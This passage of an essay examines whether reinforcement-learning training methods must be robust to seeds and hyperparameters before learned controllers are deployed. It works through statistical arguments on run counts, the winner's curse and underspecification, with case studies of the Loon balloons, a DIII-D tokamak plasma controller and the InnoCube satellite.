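A series of runs without failures shows that the seed rarely matters at the settings tested, but not whether the method would still work after a small change, such as a slightly different learning rate or a library update. Testing each of H combinations of settings N times takes N × H runs, and this number grows quickly as more settings are varied. Five settings with three values each give 243 combinations, so running each combination 59 times would take 14,337 runs.

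Random sampling avoids this. Patterson and colleagues describe treating the hyperparameters as unknown, drawing complete configurations at random and measuring how much performance changes. For a safety assessment, engineers could sample from a small region around their chosen configuration. For example, they might vary the learning rate between half and twice its chosen value, change the batch size and network width by up to a quarter, and pick one of two library versions. Each run would get its own random combination and a new seed.

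Each of these runs is an independent draw from the region, so the table above applies here too. If 59 runs all succeed, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate across the region is below 5 per cent, however many settings they varied.

The region should cover plausible changes. Patterson and colleagues warn that an unreasonably wide range can make any algorithm look sensitive, and a very narrow one would make the test too easy. The result is an average over the region. If every run fails when both the learning rate and the batch size are in the top fifth of their ranges, the overall failure share is 4 per cent. The claim of less than 5 per cent is then true, but the engineers have a 9 per cent chance of seeing no failures and so not learning that this part of the region is unsafe.

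A second group of runs, with the chosen settings fixed and only the seed varied, helps explain failures. If 12 of 59 runs fail in the region but only one fails at the chosen settings, the settings are probably responsible. If about 12 fail in each group, the method is sensitive to the seed. To find which setting matters, the engineers can compare the values in failed and successful runs, or test several fixed values of one setting while the others vary at random. Runs that diverge or crash count as failures in both groups.

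How long the runs take depends mostly on the simulator. Adkins and colleagues trained more than 4.3 million controllers in about 4.5 years of graphics-processor time, or about 33 seconds per run. At that rate, 299 runs would take less than three hours. Agarwal and colleagues cite more than 1,000 processor-days for five runs on each of about 50 Atari games, or roughly four days per run. At that rate, 299 runs would take more than three years on one processor, and even 59 would take about eight months. On a physical robot, where each run also causes wear and risks damage, that many runs are usually impractical.

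Engineers can save runs by stopping a test as soon as failures exceed the agreed number, so only a good method has to complete the full test. A method that fails 30 per cent of the time produces its first failure after 3.3 runs on average, so rejecting a very fragile method takes few runs.

Another way to save computation is to use few runs per setting to choose a configuration, and most of the runs to check it. In their 2024 procedure, Patterson and colleagues try every setting with fewer than 30 runs, only three in one example, and then train the best one 100 times or more. The first stage may miss the best setting. This matters much less in a safety assessment than in research on how good an algorithm can be, because the engineers need to know whether the configuration they will actually use is reliable.

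Using the same seeds in both groups could also help, because each pair of runs would then differ only in its settings. Patterson and colleagues recommend this pairing for comparing algorithms, since differences due to luck can partly cancel. Pairing may save few runs for controllers like those of Bjorck and colleagues, whose paired runs had almost unrelated scores. Shorter training runs would save more computation, but the results of Töpperwien and colleagues suggest that settings that pass a short test may not suit a full-length run.

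## Does the training method matter if only one policy is deployed?

A chemical plant or an aircraft with a learned controller runs one frozen policy. The engineers may have discarded nine others, but those will never control the plant or aircraft. Failed training runs are then a production cost, like a foundry's scrapped castings. If 30 per cent of pendulum runs fail, a team needs about 1.4 runs on average to get a working policy, and computing time costs much less than an accident.

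The objection can be made stronger. A policy's return J(θ, d) depends on its parameters θ and the operating conditions d, and the seed, hyperparameters and code affect the return only by determining θ. If a fragile method and a robust one produced the same parameters, the two controllers would act identically in every situation, and an assessor who knew this would have no reason to approve one and reject the other.

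Failed runs are also easy to recognise. Bjorck and colleagues found that their scores varied much less with the choice of test episodes than between runs, so a short test should separate a walker that never learned from one that walks. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) reports that practitioners usually take policies with high enough rewards and deploy one that does well in real-world tests, but it calls the choice among them an open question.

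In practice, engineers see a policy's scores only from a limited number of episodes, under the conditions they thought to test. The objection that the training method doesn't matter if only one policy is deployed relies on engineers being able to find out how good that policy is.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a team trains 50 policies, each of which fails in 1 per cent of episodes, and tests each one for 100 episodes. A policy has a 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, chance of passing its test without a failure, so about 18 of the 50 will have perfect records. The team picks one of the 18 and reports no failures in 100 episodes, but this policy still fails as often as the other 49. If the team had trained only one policy, it would have had a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, whereas with 50 it is almost certain to find one with a perfect record.

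Average scores have the same bias. If all 50 policies have a true average return of 800, and each measured average is typically off by 10 points, the best measured score will be about 822. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that choosing the option with the highest estimate also selects for errors in its favour. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns researchers who train Atari players that choosing which seeds to report creates a related problem, because it amounts to making many comparisons and publishing the lucky ones.

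The usual remedy is to choose the policy on one set of episodes and then test it on a new set. In the example, 100 new episodes have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one failure by the chosen policy. But if the policy fails and the team moves on to the next one with a perfect record, the bias returns. Each candidate has a 37 per cent chance of passing the second test, so the team will need fewer than three attempts on average to find one that passes both. The team should decide in advance how many candidates it will try, and report that number with the result.

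New episodes also cannot correct an error that they share with the old ones. The 2026 paper on the winner's curse notes that, for predictive models, splitting the data removes the effect of luck but not bias in the model. For a controller, the model is usually a simulator. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares policies for a low-cost robot arm in simulation and on the real arm. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Among matched episodes with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm. One policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones, largely because the real bin was lighter and easier to push away. Comparisons between policies still held on the real arm, so the simulator was more useful for choosing a policy than for estimating how often it would fail.

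Selection helps when the candidates differ in quality. Suppose a good policy fails once in 10,000 episodes and a bad one once in 100. Suppose also that one training method produces bad policies in 3 per cent of runs and another in 30 per cent. The table shows the chance, calculated with Bayes' rule, that a policy is bad if it had no failures in testing.

| Test episodes without a failure | Method with 3% bad runs | Method with 30% bad runs |
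|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 30% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 14% |
| 500 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.002% |

After 100 episodes, it still matters a good deal which method produced the policy. After 1,000, an engineer has little reason to ask.

This changes if the failures are much rarer. If a bad policy fails once in 100,000 episodes and a good one never does, 1,000 episodes without a failure reduce the 30 per cent only to 29.8 per cent. Nearly everything the engineer knows about the policy then comes from the method's record. However, that record would be hard to compile, because a team that cannot detect bad policies by testing cannot count how many its method produces. The team could test 49 other policies from the same method for 1,000 episodes each, but it would learn more about the chosen policy by running those 49,000 episodes on it instead. The limits of finite testing are therefore a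 good reason to distrust a short test of a policy picked from many, but a weaker reason to demand a better training method.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two policies can have the same average and still differ in how steadily they perform. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85 per cent of the time and burns the eggs on the other days, and a second robot that cooks a decent breakfast every day. To tell such policies apart, they subtract a penalty for spread from the average return:

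LCB = average return - α × spread,

where the user chooses α. They measure spread by the median distance of the returns from their own median. This measure largely ignores outliers, which is a drawback for safety. If the superb breakfasts are all about equally good, the first robot's spread is close to zero despite the burnt eggs.

The comparison covers how much returns vary across repeated episodes of one policy. Engineers can measure this spread on the frozen policy without knowing how it was trained, so the comparison mostly supports the objection. However, the training method did predict part of the spread. On a simulated four-legged robot, policies from an evolution strategy, which tests random changes to the parameters much as Augmented Random Search does, had far steadier returns than those from SAC and TD3, though usually lower averages. On Half-Cheetah, the evolution strategy's policies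 were often no steadier than TD3's.

Differences that ordinary episodes never bring out are harder to deal with. Take the system from the earlier example, in which the distance from the target grows by 20 per cent per step without control:

next x = 1.2x + u.

Policy A applies u = -0.4x at every distance. Policy B does the same up to a distance of 1, but its push never exceeds 0.4. If every test starts within a distance of 1, the two policies take identical actions and get identical scores, even over a million episodes. Suppose a knock then moves the system to a distance of 3. Policy A reduces the distance to 2.4 at the next step and keeps reducing it. Under policy B, the distance becomes 1.2 × 3 - 0.4 = 3.2 and keeps growing, as it does from any distance beyond 2.

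D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem outside the field of control. They call a training method underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, but on versions with altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on the altered ones, although 50 copies are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

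Similar differences appeared in a system that looks for eye disease in pictures of the retina. Two copies trained with different seeds gave almost equally well-calibrated probabilities on the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type. The standard test gave no way to predict which copy would be better calibrated on the new camera.

A classifier's output does not affect its next input, so these results do not show how controllers would behave. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained controllers with two algorithms related to SAC on 18 simulated tasks, using ten seeds each. Both algorithms achieved high returns, but policies from different seeds chose very different actions in the same states. On a running task where returns were high, one policy began with a small hop, another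 walked first, and a third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. A high return therefore does not fully determine how a controller behaves, although different gaits may be equally safe and the experiments did not test which policies would cope worse with a fault.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives more direct evidence of hidden weaknesses. Controllers trained against a single adversary, a second learned program that disturbs them, scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from training runs with other seeds. Their final training scores would have made them look robust. Controllers trained against three adversaries at once did not have this weakness.

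Such differences also appear on real robots. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, the two seeds of Diffusion Policy were about equally bad at grasping a ball at the first attempt, succeeding in 2 of 10 episodes and 1 of 20. But one policy recovered from its misses and reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, while the other did so in only 2 of 20.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, report that some seeds produced policies that worked less reliably on the real robot. To insert a peg into a hole, some policies learned to drop it above the hole and catch it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing and often failed on the real robot. Yin and colleagues therefore trained several policies, added random errors to their actions in simulation, and kept the one that still succeeded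 most often. They say this test correlated well with real performance, but give no figures for the correlation.

A defender of the objection can point out that the solution here was a better test of the frozen policy, with no change to the training method. A difference between policies remains hidden only until someone tests for it, so the practical difficulty is knowing what to test for. Other training runs can help with this. If ten policies with equal scores all respond to a dim camera in the same way but each respond differently to a slippery floor, the response to slippery floors depends on chance in training, and engineers should test the chosen policy there with particular care. D'Amour and colleagues use retrained copies in much this way to find out which properties a training method does not determine.

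Agreement between the copies is weaker evidence, since policies trained in the same simulator can all fail because of the same error in it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these shared failures, which come from a mismatch between training and use, from failures that vary with the seed. A training method with no run-to-run variation would remove only the seed-dependent failures.

### When the policy has to be replaced

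Even thorough testing validates a policy only for the machine on which engineers tested it. Yin and colleagues' policy normally took about 5 milliseconds to compute an action. When they artificially raised this to 60 milliseconds, the robot became jittery and performed substantially worse. A slower computer or a heavier processing load could cause such a delay. Over a plant's life, computers and processing loads change, valves wear, and sensors are replaced. Engineers can sometimes convert a new sensor's readings into the old format and keep the policy. Otherwise they have to train again, so the training method matters again.

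The method may also work less well on the changed machine. Yin and colleagues found that training often failed to converge when they gave the simulated arm realistic joint friction from the start, so they had to train without friction first and add it gradually. A team that had trained only on the frictionless version would have seen mostly successful runs and had little warning that the method could fail on an arm with more friction.

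Settings tuned for one training run can fail in the next, even if the machine has not changed. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) used an automatic search to tune PPO on the acrobot with a single seed. The chosen settings averaged a score of 71 (lower is better) in the tuning runs but 341 on ten new seeds. Settings from a simple random search scored slightly worse in tuning, at 78, but much better on new seeds, at 137. A team that tuned on a single seed could deploy its one good policy, archive the settings, and discover the problem only when it needs to train a replacement.

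When a controller has to be retrained, one option is to train until a policy passes and then repeat all the tests. This is sound, and even a more reliable training method would require repeating the tests, because the new policy is a different function from the old one. But it can take a long time. If the original approval rested on six months of supervised operation, each new sensor might require another six months.

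Suppose the old policy has run for 10,000 hours without an incident. Those hours are evidence about its replacement only if the training method tends to produce policies that behave alike. Similar returns don't guarantee this, as the hopping and walking policies of Hussing and colleagues show. The method needs something closer to what they define as behavioural consistency, the average difference between the actions of two independently trained policies over the states that the method's policies visit. If this difference is close to zero, a retrained policy will do much the same as the old one in familiar situations. It still might act differently in states that neither policy visited, or once the machine itself has changed.

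A consistent training method also makes it easier to interpret a test after a modification. If a robot stops more slowly after engineers replace its distance sensor and retrain its policy, the cause may be the new sensor or a new seed that produced a more sluggish policy. Hussing and colleagues argue that such ambiguity makes safety validation unreliable, because an apparent improvement may be due to chance. With an inconsistent method, the engineers would have to train several policies with each sensor to identify the cause.

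### When the controller keeps learning

The training method does matter if the deployed controller keeps adjusting its parameters while it operates, because tests of the starting policy cover it only until the first update. In simulations, Rahn and colleagues found many policies for which up to about a tenth of single updates cut the return by more than half. If each update independently had even a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, a controller that made 100 updates would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful update. Engineers could make the updates smaller than those in the simulations, and a later update might restore performance, but a real machine may have had a collision by then.

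Run-to-run variation also affects a fleet differently when robots learn in operation. If a company copies one frozen policy to a thousand robots, they all share a single training run, and the company can concentrate its testing on that policy. Letting each robot learn by itself starts a thousand separate runs. If the method fails in 30 per cent of runs, the company would have about 300 bad robots already in use, rather than failed policies it could discard before deployment.

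A company can avoid this by collecting data from the robots, training a new policy elsewhere, and testing it before release. The controller then changes in steps, and engineers can assess each version as a frozen policy.

### Where the objection holds

The training method doesn't matter when engineers can establish the deployed policy's safety without relying on how it was trained. For example, the simple linear controller with a gain of 0.25 shrinks the distance from the target by 5 per cent at every step from every starting point, however the engineer chose the gain. A similar guarantee is possible for a small frozen network on a well-modelled machine, if a formal proof covers every state the machine can reach. The proof still depends on the model of the machine, but not on how many training runs failed.

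Testing can serve the same purpose if failures are easy to detect and episodes are short. Applying the rule of thumb for runs to episodes, a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 requires about 30,000 episodes without a failure. A sorting machine that completes a cycle every ten seconds could run that many in three and a half days. The team would have to choose the policy before testing begins and include the variety of objects and faults that the machine will meet in service.

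Yin and colleagues collected 41 attempts at inserting a peg in about 25 minutes of continuous operation. Even if all 41 had succeeded, they would have supported only a claim that the failure rate was below about 7 per cent, and 30,000 attempts at that pace would take nearly two weeks. By the same rule, an aircraft that may fail at most once in ten million flight hours would need 30 million hours of testing, which would take a single aircraft more than 3,000 years. Test hours also provide little evidence of safety if they leave out the conditions in which the policy fails. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of the differences between simulation and real machines, warns that two policies with the same success rate may differ greatly in robustness, and that some of their failures can be critical.

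Even if only one policy is deployed, the training method matters when nobody can prove or test enough about that policy, when the machine changes more often than engineers can repeat the full assessment, or when the controller learns in service. A robust training method is valuable in these cases but not sufficient. Even 299 successful training runs cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in ten million hours, because the test could not detect failures that rare in any of the 299 policies.

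The 2018 argument therefore needs a narrower premise, that variation between training runs leaves engineers uncertain about a deployed policy to the extent that they cannot check the policy itself. Robust training is one source of evidence about safety. It deserves little weight if engineers can prove the controller safe, and much more if they can test it only briefly or have to retrain it often.

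## How learned controllers on real machines were trained and chosen

In 2018 Mania and colleagues knew of no model-free method that had controlled a physical system outside a research demonstration. By the end of 2020 such a method was steering a commercial fleet of balloons, and learned controllers have since held a fusion plasma in shape and turned a satellite in orbit. These teams' published accounts of their training runs, tests and safeguards show how engineers have handled the uncertainty of using a fragile method.

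### Balloons in the stratosphere

Loon, an Alphabet subsidiary, provided mobile internet from high-altitude balloons. The balloons could only rise or sink, so they steered by moving to an altitude where the wind blew the right way. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned controller for this task. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), by Loon's chief technology officer, explains how the company put it to use.

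The policy learned from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with it over Peru, next to a balloon that used StationSeeker, a navigation program engineers had refined over many years. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. As Candido concedes, two balloons can differ by luck, so Loon then flew about three balloons at a time over the Pacific for 39 days, for a total of nearly 3,000 flight hours. The learned controller stayed within 50 km of its target more often than StationSeeker and used less power. Loon then moved it into normal operation, and the company closed in 2021.

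Secondary accounts give different figures for how often the learned controller stayed in range. tkukurin (2020), in notes on the journal paper titled *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, reports 79 per cent of the time for the learned controller and 72 per cent for StationSeeker. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives about 55 per cent for the learned controller. The lower figure may come from simulation, because tkukurin also notes that the balloons did better in real flight than in the simulated evaluation, which contained an artificially large share of difficult conditions.

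Candido does not say how many training runs Loon did or how it chose the policies it flew. The Pacific test used a later revision of the controller than the Peru test, so Loon had at least two policies good enough to fly. Because both were selected, they don't show how many runs failed.

Loon wrapped the network in a safety layer, although Candido does not list what the layer checked. The slow pace of the task was probably a safeguard too, because the policy made a decision about once a minute, which gave operators time to notice a bad one. A wrong decision would mostly have reduced coverage and wasted power.

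### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so the control system has to adjust the currents in the surrounding coils continually. Conventional systems first estimate the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and then correct deviations from the target shape. In 2022 a team led by Jonas Degrave trained a neural network to compute the coil commands directly from the measurements. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues did the same for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025).

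The policy sends commands to 18 coils 4,000 times a second. Training it with SAC in a simulator took less than 24 hours per controller on 512 processor threads. Each training episode began from a slightly different plasma, with different temperatures and coil currents, and the simulated sensors were noisy.

Subbotin and colleagues prepared four controllers, no two from the same set-up. The two for the first experimental session learned from different reference plasmas. The two for the second shared a reference plasma but read different numbers of sensors. The team does not report seeds, how many settings it tried, or whether it discarded any controllers. Even if it discarded none, and we treat the four as runs of one method, four successes out of four would support only the claim that fewer than about 53 per cent of runs fail.

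The team introduced the controllers gradually. The learned policy took over near the end of a plasma shot, so that a failure would not spoil other scientists' experiments. The first test lasted half a second, with DIII-D's standard fast controller for vertical position still running. In the next shot the policy ran for three seconds, although no training episode had lasted longer than one second. Partway through, the team switched off the standard vertical controller, and control did not get worse.

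In the first session, the policy held the centre of the plasma in place, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. The operators were heating this plasma more strongly than the reference plasma, and the policy drove the coils with 15 per cent less total current. In the simulations used to train for that session, the plasma had always cooled during an episode. For the second session, the team kept the temperature profile constant within each episode and varied it between episodes. The new controllers showed no visible disturbance when the heating changed. They had also been trained on more recorded plasma states, so the new treatment of temperature may not explain the whole improvement.

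The team found this weakness by testing on the machine. Training more seeds before the first session would probably not have revealed it, because every policy would have learned from the same cooling plasma.

In 11 later shots, one of the new controllers usually kept the average error in the plasma's shape below 1.2 cm. The X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, was typically about 4 cm off vertically. To exclude transient effects, Subbotin and colleagues used only the last tenth of a second of each test, so the figures leave out any errors just after the policy took over.

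Loss of control can end a shot and damage the machine, so a bad policy could be expensive. For a future power plant, Subbotin and colleagues suggest defining a narrow range of normal operation and triggering machine protection whenever the plasma leaves it. Work on such controllers continues, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites journal papers from the same year on learned magnetic control for DIII-D and for EAST, a Chinese tokamak.

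### A satellite in orbit

InnoCube, a 4.2 kg German research satellite launched in January 2025, carried the first learned controller to turn a spacecraft in orbit, according to *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025). Once a second, the controller sets the torque on three reaction wheels, spinning discs that turn the satellite one way when a motor accelerates them the other way.

Djebko and colleagues trained a base policy in simulation with a modified PPO. They varied the satellite's resistance to rotation by up to 15 per cent and added sensor noise measured in a vacuum chamber. After the launch, operators tightened the limits on rotation and wheel speed, so the team trained the base policy for another billion steps to produce the flight policy. The team published the reward formulas and most of the hyperparameters, but not the number of seeds or a rule for choosing among policies.

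The first test took place on 30 October 2025, while the satellite was in contact with the ground. It used the base policy, which had never trained under the new limits. The policy brought all three angles within 1 degree of the target in 114 seconds and kept them there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. In December the flight policy completed one series of seven turns and another of six, all to within 1 degree. InnoCube's ordinary controller achieved this in three of seven turns and two of six, but it was designed for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good a conventional controller could be. By the calculation used earlier for training runs, thirteen successes in thirteen turns show only that fewer than about 21 per cent of turns are likely to fail.

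Six turns in the first series were identical, and Djebko and colleagues simulated the same six for comparison. The table shows how long the policy took to settle within 1 degree.

| Turn | In orbit | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 s | 38 s |
| 3 | 66 s | 38 s |
| 4 | 44 s | 36 s |
| 5 | 96 s | 38 s |
| 6 | 74 s | 38 s |
| 7 | 44 s | 36 s |

Turn times varied by 2 seconds in simulation and by 52 seconds in orbit. Every turn used the same frozen policy, so the training seed cannot explain the spread. At low speeds, the real reaction wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds, which the simulator did not model. The policy eventually pointed the satellite about as accurately as in simulation, but if a mission had required every turn to finish within 60 seconds, the policy would have passed in simulation and failed on four of the six turns in orbit.

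A separate monitoring program would switch the policy off if the InnoCube satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second or broke another limit, but it never had to intervene. Each unsupervised experiment could last at most 15 minutes. Switching the policy off was safe because the satellite's solar panels collect enough power even when it tumbles, whereas an aircraft or a car at speed has no similarly safe off state.

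Another satellite project tested each policy far more often, though on the ground. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) reports 10,000 runs for each of nine controllers and gives the worst case as well as the average. The controllers also turned a test bench with representative flight hardware, once with a failed wheel. If a controller had no failures in 10,000 runs, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000 under the conditions tested.

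### The runs that go unreported

The number of runs behind a published controller can be very large. Elle Miller, a doctoral researcher who trains robot hands and arms in simulation, reports in *The art of robot reinforcement learning* (2026) that she logged nearly 7,000 runs for her first project. On another occasion, she struggled with a basic task for weeks, adjusting other parts of the training method, before she used an automatic search and found that the hyperparameters were the problem.

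Most runs in a log of training runs test different rewards, code or settings, so they do not measure run-to-run variation. But an assessor needs to know about these runs to judge the final controller's test record, and a reader who sees only that controller cannot tell how many attempts came before it. Miller advises researchers to train with at least five seeds from early in a project, so that they do not mistake one lucky policy for a method that works.

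Yin and colleagues published the rule they used to pick a policy for their peg-inserting robot arm, so an assessor can examine and repeat it. The published papers on the plasma and satellite controllers include nothing comparable for an assessor to check.

### Training repeatedly on a real robot

Repeating training runs takes much longer when the policy learns on the machine itself. Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots*, repeated runs on an industrial arm that learned to move its tip to random points using two of its joints. An earlier study had tried 30 random sets of hyperparameters on the same task. Lynnerup and colleagues took the five best sets for TRPO and the five best for PPO, and trained policies with each set ten times, using different seeds. The hundred runs took 300 hours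 of robot time.

The table shows their results for PPO. Higher scores are better.

| Setting | Score in the earlier study | Average of the repeated runs | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 137 | 117 to 158 |
| 2 | 150 | 87 | 58 to 115 |
| 3 | 138 | 90 | 64 to 118 |
| 4 | 137 | 119 | 108 to 130 |
| 5 | 136 | 82 | 63 to 104 |

All five settings did worse than in the earlier study, and the second and fourth swapped ranks. With TRPO, four of the five did worse and the best two swapped ranks, although their intervals overlapped. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, because the earlier study reported one score per setting and the five best of 30 such scores were probably all partly due to luck.

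Lynnerup and colleagues calculated that only one of the ten original scores was plausible given their repetitions. That test was too strict because it compared single scores with the likely range of a ten-run average, and single runs vary about three times as much as that average. For PPO's second setting, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 46 between runs, so the original score of 150 was only 1.4 standard deviations above the average. Lynnerup and colleagues concluded that one run does not represent what a setting can do, not that the earlier study was irreproducible.

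One PPO run with the fourth setting failed for unknown reasons. The researchers excluded it as an outlier, so the table's figures for that setting come from nine runs. For a safety assessment, this would have been the most important run of the hundred, because one failure in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 40 per cent.

Lynnerup and colleagues also trained TRPO ten times with the same seed and settings. In the manufacturer's simulator, the learning curves stayed close together. On the real arm, the first seven runs were similar and the last three diverged. They suspected delayed sensor readings but could not establish the cause. A real machine adds variation that no seed controls, and the machine can change during an experiment. If two settings are tested on different days, a slower network connection on one day could make that day's setting look worse.

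### Do simulated rankings hold on hardware?

Training in simulation saves robot time, but teams then have to rely on simulated results to choose the better policy. In one large comparison, the simulated result held for real balloons. Loon's learned controller clearly beat StationSeeker in simulation, then over Peru and again over the Pacific. The comparisons between policies in *SO-101 Bench* also held on the real arm.

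These comparisons were between different designs. Choosing among seeds of one method is harder, because their simulated scores may be nearly identical. Yin and colleagues added random errors before ranking their policies, because one of the policies that dropped the peg and caught it again could otherwise have ranked first on ordinary simulated success.

If a policy's settling time varies from 44 to 96 seconds on identical turns, one turn each is not enough to compare two policies in orbit, however accurate the instruments are. The InnoCube team could have compared policies over many turns, since the satellite can store several and switch between them on command. Djebko and colleagues report flights of only the base policy and the flight policy they trained from it.

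### How far the teams met the 2018 condition

Mania and colleagues asked for these algorithms to be simplified and made more robust before they entered mission-critical control. The teams simplified the policies that run on the machines, but not the training. The satellite's policy has three hidden layers of 64 units and fits in a file of about 105 kilobytes, and the plasma policy is also a small network. Djebko and colleagues modified PPO to train two groups of actuators on different timescales, and kept part of the result for a second round of training. Subbotin and colleagues gave the network that predicts future reward exact information that the policy never sees. In their comparison, this made training about twice as fast and raised the return, but they report no spread between seeds, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

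The teams also made their policies more robust to variation in the machine by varying the simulated machine during training. None of them published evidence that the training method was robust to seeds, hyperparameters or code, though it may have been. Four plasma controllers from four set-ups all worked on the real machine, which would be surprising if most training runs failed and the team had discarded none. But an assessor would need to know how many runs the team attempted before concluding that the method was robust.

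According to the published evidence, the teams partly met the condition. They also relied on hardware tests, strict limits and the fact that a policy failure would have been tolerable. This approach worked. Loon's case counts against a literal reading of the 2018 sentence. Its service depended on navigation, so the controller was mission-critical in the ordinary sense, yet the company used it without publicly showing that its training method was robust.

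A wrong action by the policy was unlikely to injure anyone in any of these cases, so none was safety-critical in that sense. A balloon could drift out of range, a plasma shot could end early, and a satellite could tumble until its operators reset it. The teams could therefore learn from failures on the real machine, as Subbotin and colleagues did between their two sessions. A team working on a passenger aircraft would have to find a problem like the plasma's drift towards the wall before anyone was on board.

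## Training methods that are less sensitive

The teams behind the balloons, the plasma controllers and the satellite did not publicly show that their training methods were robust. Other researchers have tried to build robust methods. In the same 2018 paper that criticised the field, Mania and colleagues made an early attempt by removing as many parts of the training method as possible.

### Random search with fewer parts

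Mania and colleagues started from basic random search, a technique at least 50 years old. Every entry of the policy matrix M starts at zero. In each round, the program draws N random matrices δ and runs two episodes for each, one with M + νδ and one with M - νδ, where ν sets the size of the change. It then moves M towards the changes that scored better:

M ← M + (α / N) × sum of (r₊ - r₋) δ.

Here r₊ and r₋ are the returns of the two episodes, and α is the step size.

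The unstable system used earlier, next x = (1.2 - k)x, shows why the basic version needs modifying. Here the matrix is the single number k, which must lie between 0.2 and 2.2 to stabilise the system. Suppose k starts at 0, ν and α are both 0.1, and the first random draw is δ = 0.5. The program tries k = 0.05 and k = -0.05. Over the first ten states, the squared distances add up to 47.6 and 152.4. The return is the negative of this sum, so the two returns differ by 104.8 and k moves by 0.1 × 104.8 × 0.5, or 5.2. Increasing k was correct, but at k = 5.2 the distance from the target quadruples at every step.

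Augmented Random Search divides each update step by the standard deviation of the returns in that round. In the example, the standard deviation is 52.4, so k moves only to 0.1. The division matters more as training goes on, because a small change to a good walking policy can make the humanoid fall early, so the returns vary widely. Mania and colleagues report that without the division, the update steps for the humanoid's policy in round 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

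They also rescaled the observations. If one measurement ranges from 90 to 100 and another from -1 to 1, the same change to a matrix entry affects the action far more when that entry multiplies the first measurement. The program therefore subtracts each measurement's running average and divides by its running standard deviation. In the final version, it also ranks the random changes by the better of their two returns and ignores the lowest-ranked ones. The table shows how many episodes each version needed to reach a target return.

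| Simulated body | Scaled steps only | With rescaled observations | Also ignoring poor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 427 | 427 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,240 | 2,720 | 1,707 |
| Hopper | 89,493 | 3,013 | 1,973 |
| Four-legged robot | 101,066 | 60,533 | 20,800 |
| Two-legged walker | 392,000 | 89,600 | 24,000 |
| Humanoid | never | 142,600 | 142,600 |

These figures are averages over three seeds, with the best settings for each version. Even in such a simple method, two small additions can cut the training time on Hopper by a factor of 45. A team that left them out would be using a very different method with almost the same name.

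The method's results still varied greatly over a hundred seeds, even though it avoids two common sources of randomness by starting from a zero matrix and adding no random actions. The seed still determines which changes the program tries and where the episodes start. Simplifying an algorithm also doesn't change the task, which still has many mediocre solutions, such as hopping on one leg. A search that improves the policy in small steps can stop at any of them. Standing still was such a common result that, during training, Mania and colleagues removed the bonus that the simulated bodies get for not falling. That fix is specific to the task, and an engineer with a different machine would have to find another.

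The method also still depended on its hyperparameters. Mania and colleagues pooled the results from all the hyperparameters they had tried and found success rates similar to those over a hundred seeds with good hyperparameters. They concluded that the method was not highly sensitive to hyperparameters, but this comparison is lenient because the results varied widely between seeds.

The method's simplicity did reduce the processor time needed to measure the spread in results. Training the humanoid typically took 12 to 17 hours of processor time, compared with about 200 for Evolution Strategies, a related but more complicated method that trains neural networks. An engineer who needs 59 successful runs to support a claim about the share of runs that fail could get them much sooner with the simpler method.

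### Stabilising the networks

Most research has kept the neural networks and tried to make their training more stable. Bjorck and colleagues first checked whether poor image processing caused failed runs. Starting with image-processing layers from a successful run hardly changed the spread in results, so they turned to the size of the network's outputs and traced many of the failures to motor commands stuck near full strength.

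The last layer of a policy network computes a weighted sum of features, the numbers that the layer before it puts out. If the features grow large, so does the sum. Bjorck and colleagues divided the list of features Λ by its own length before the last layer L used it:

action = tanh(L Λ / ‖Λ‖).

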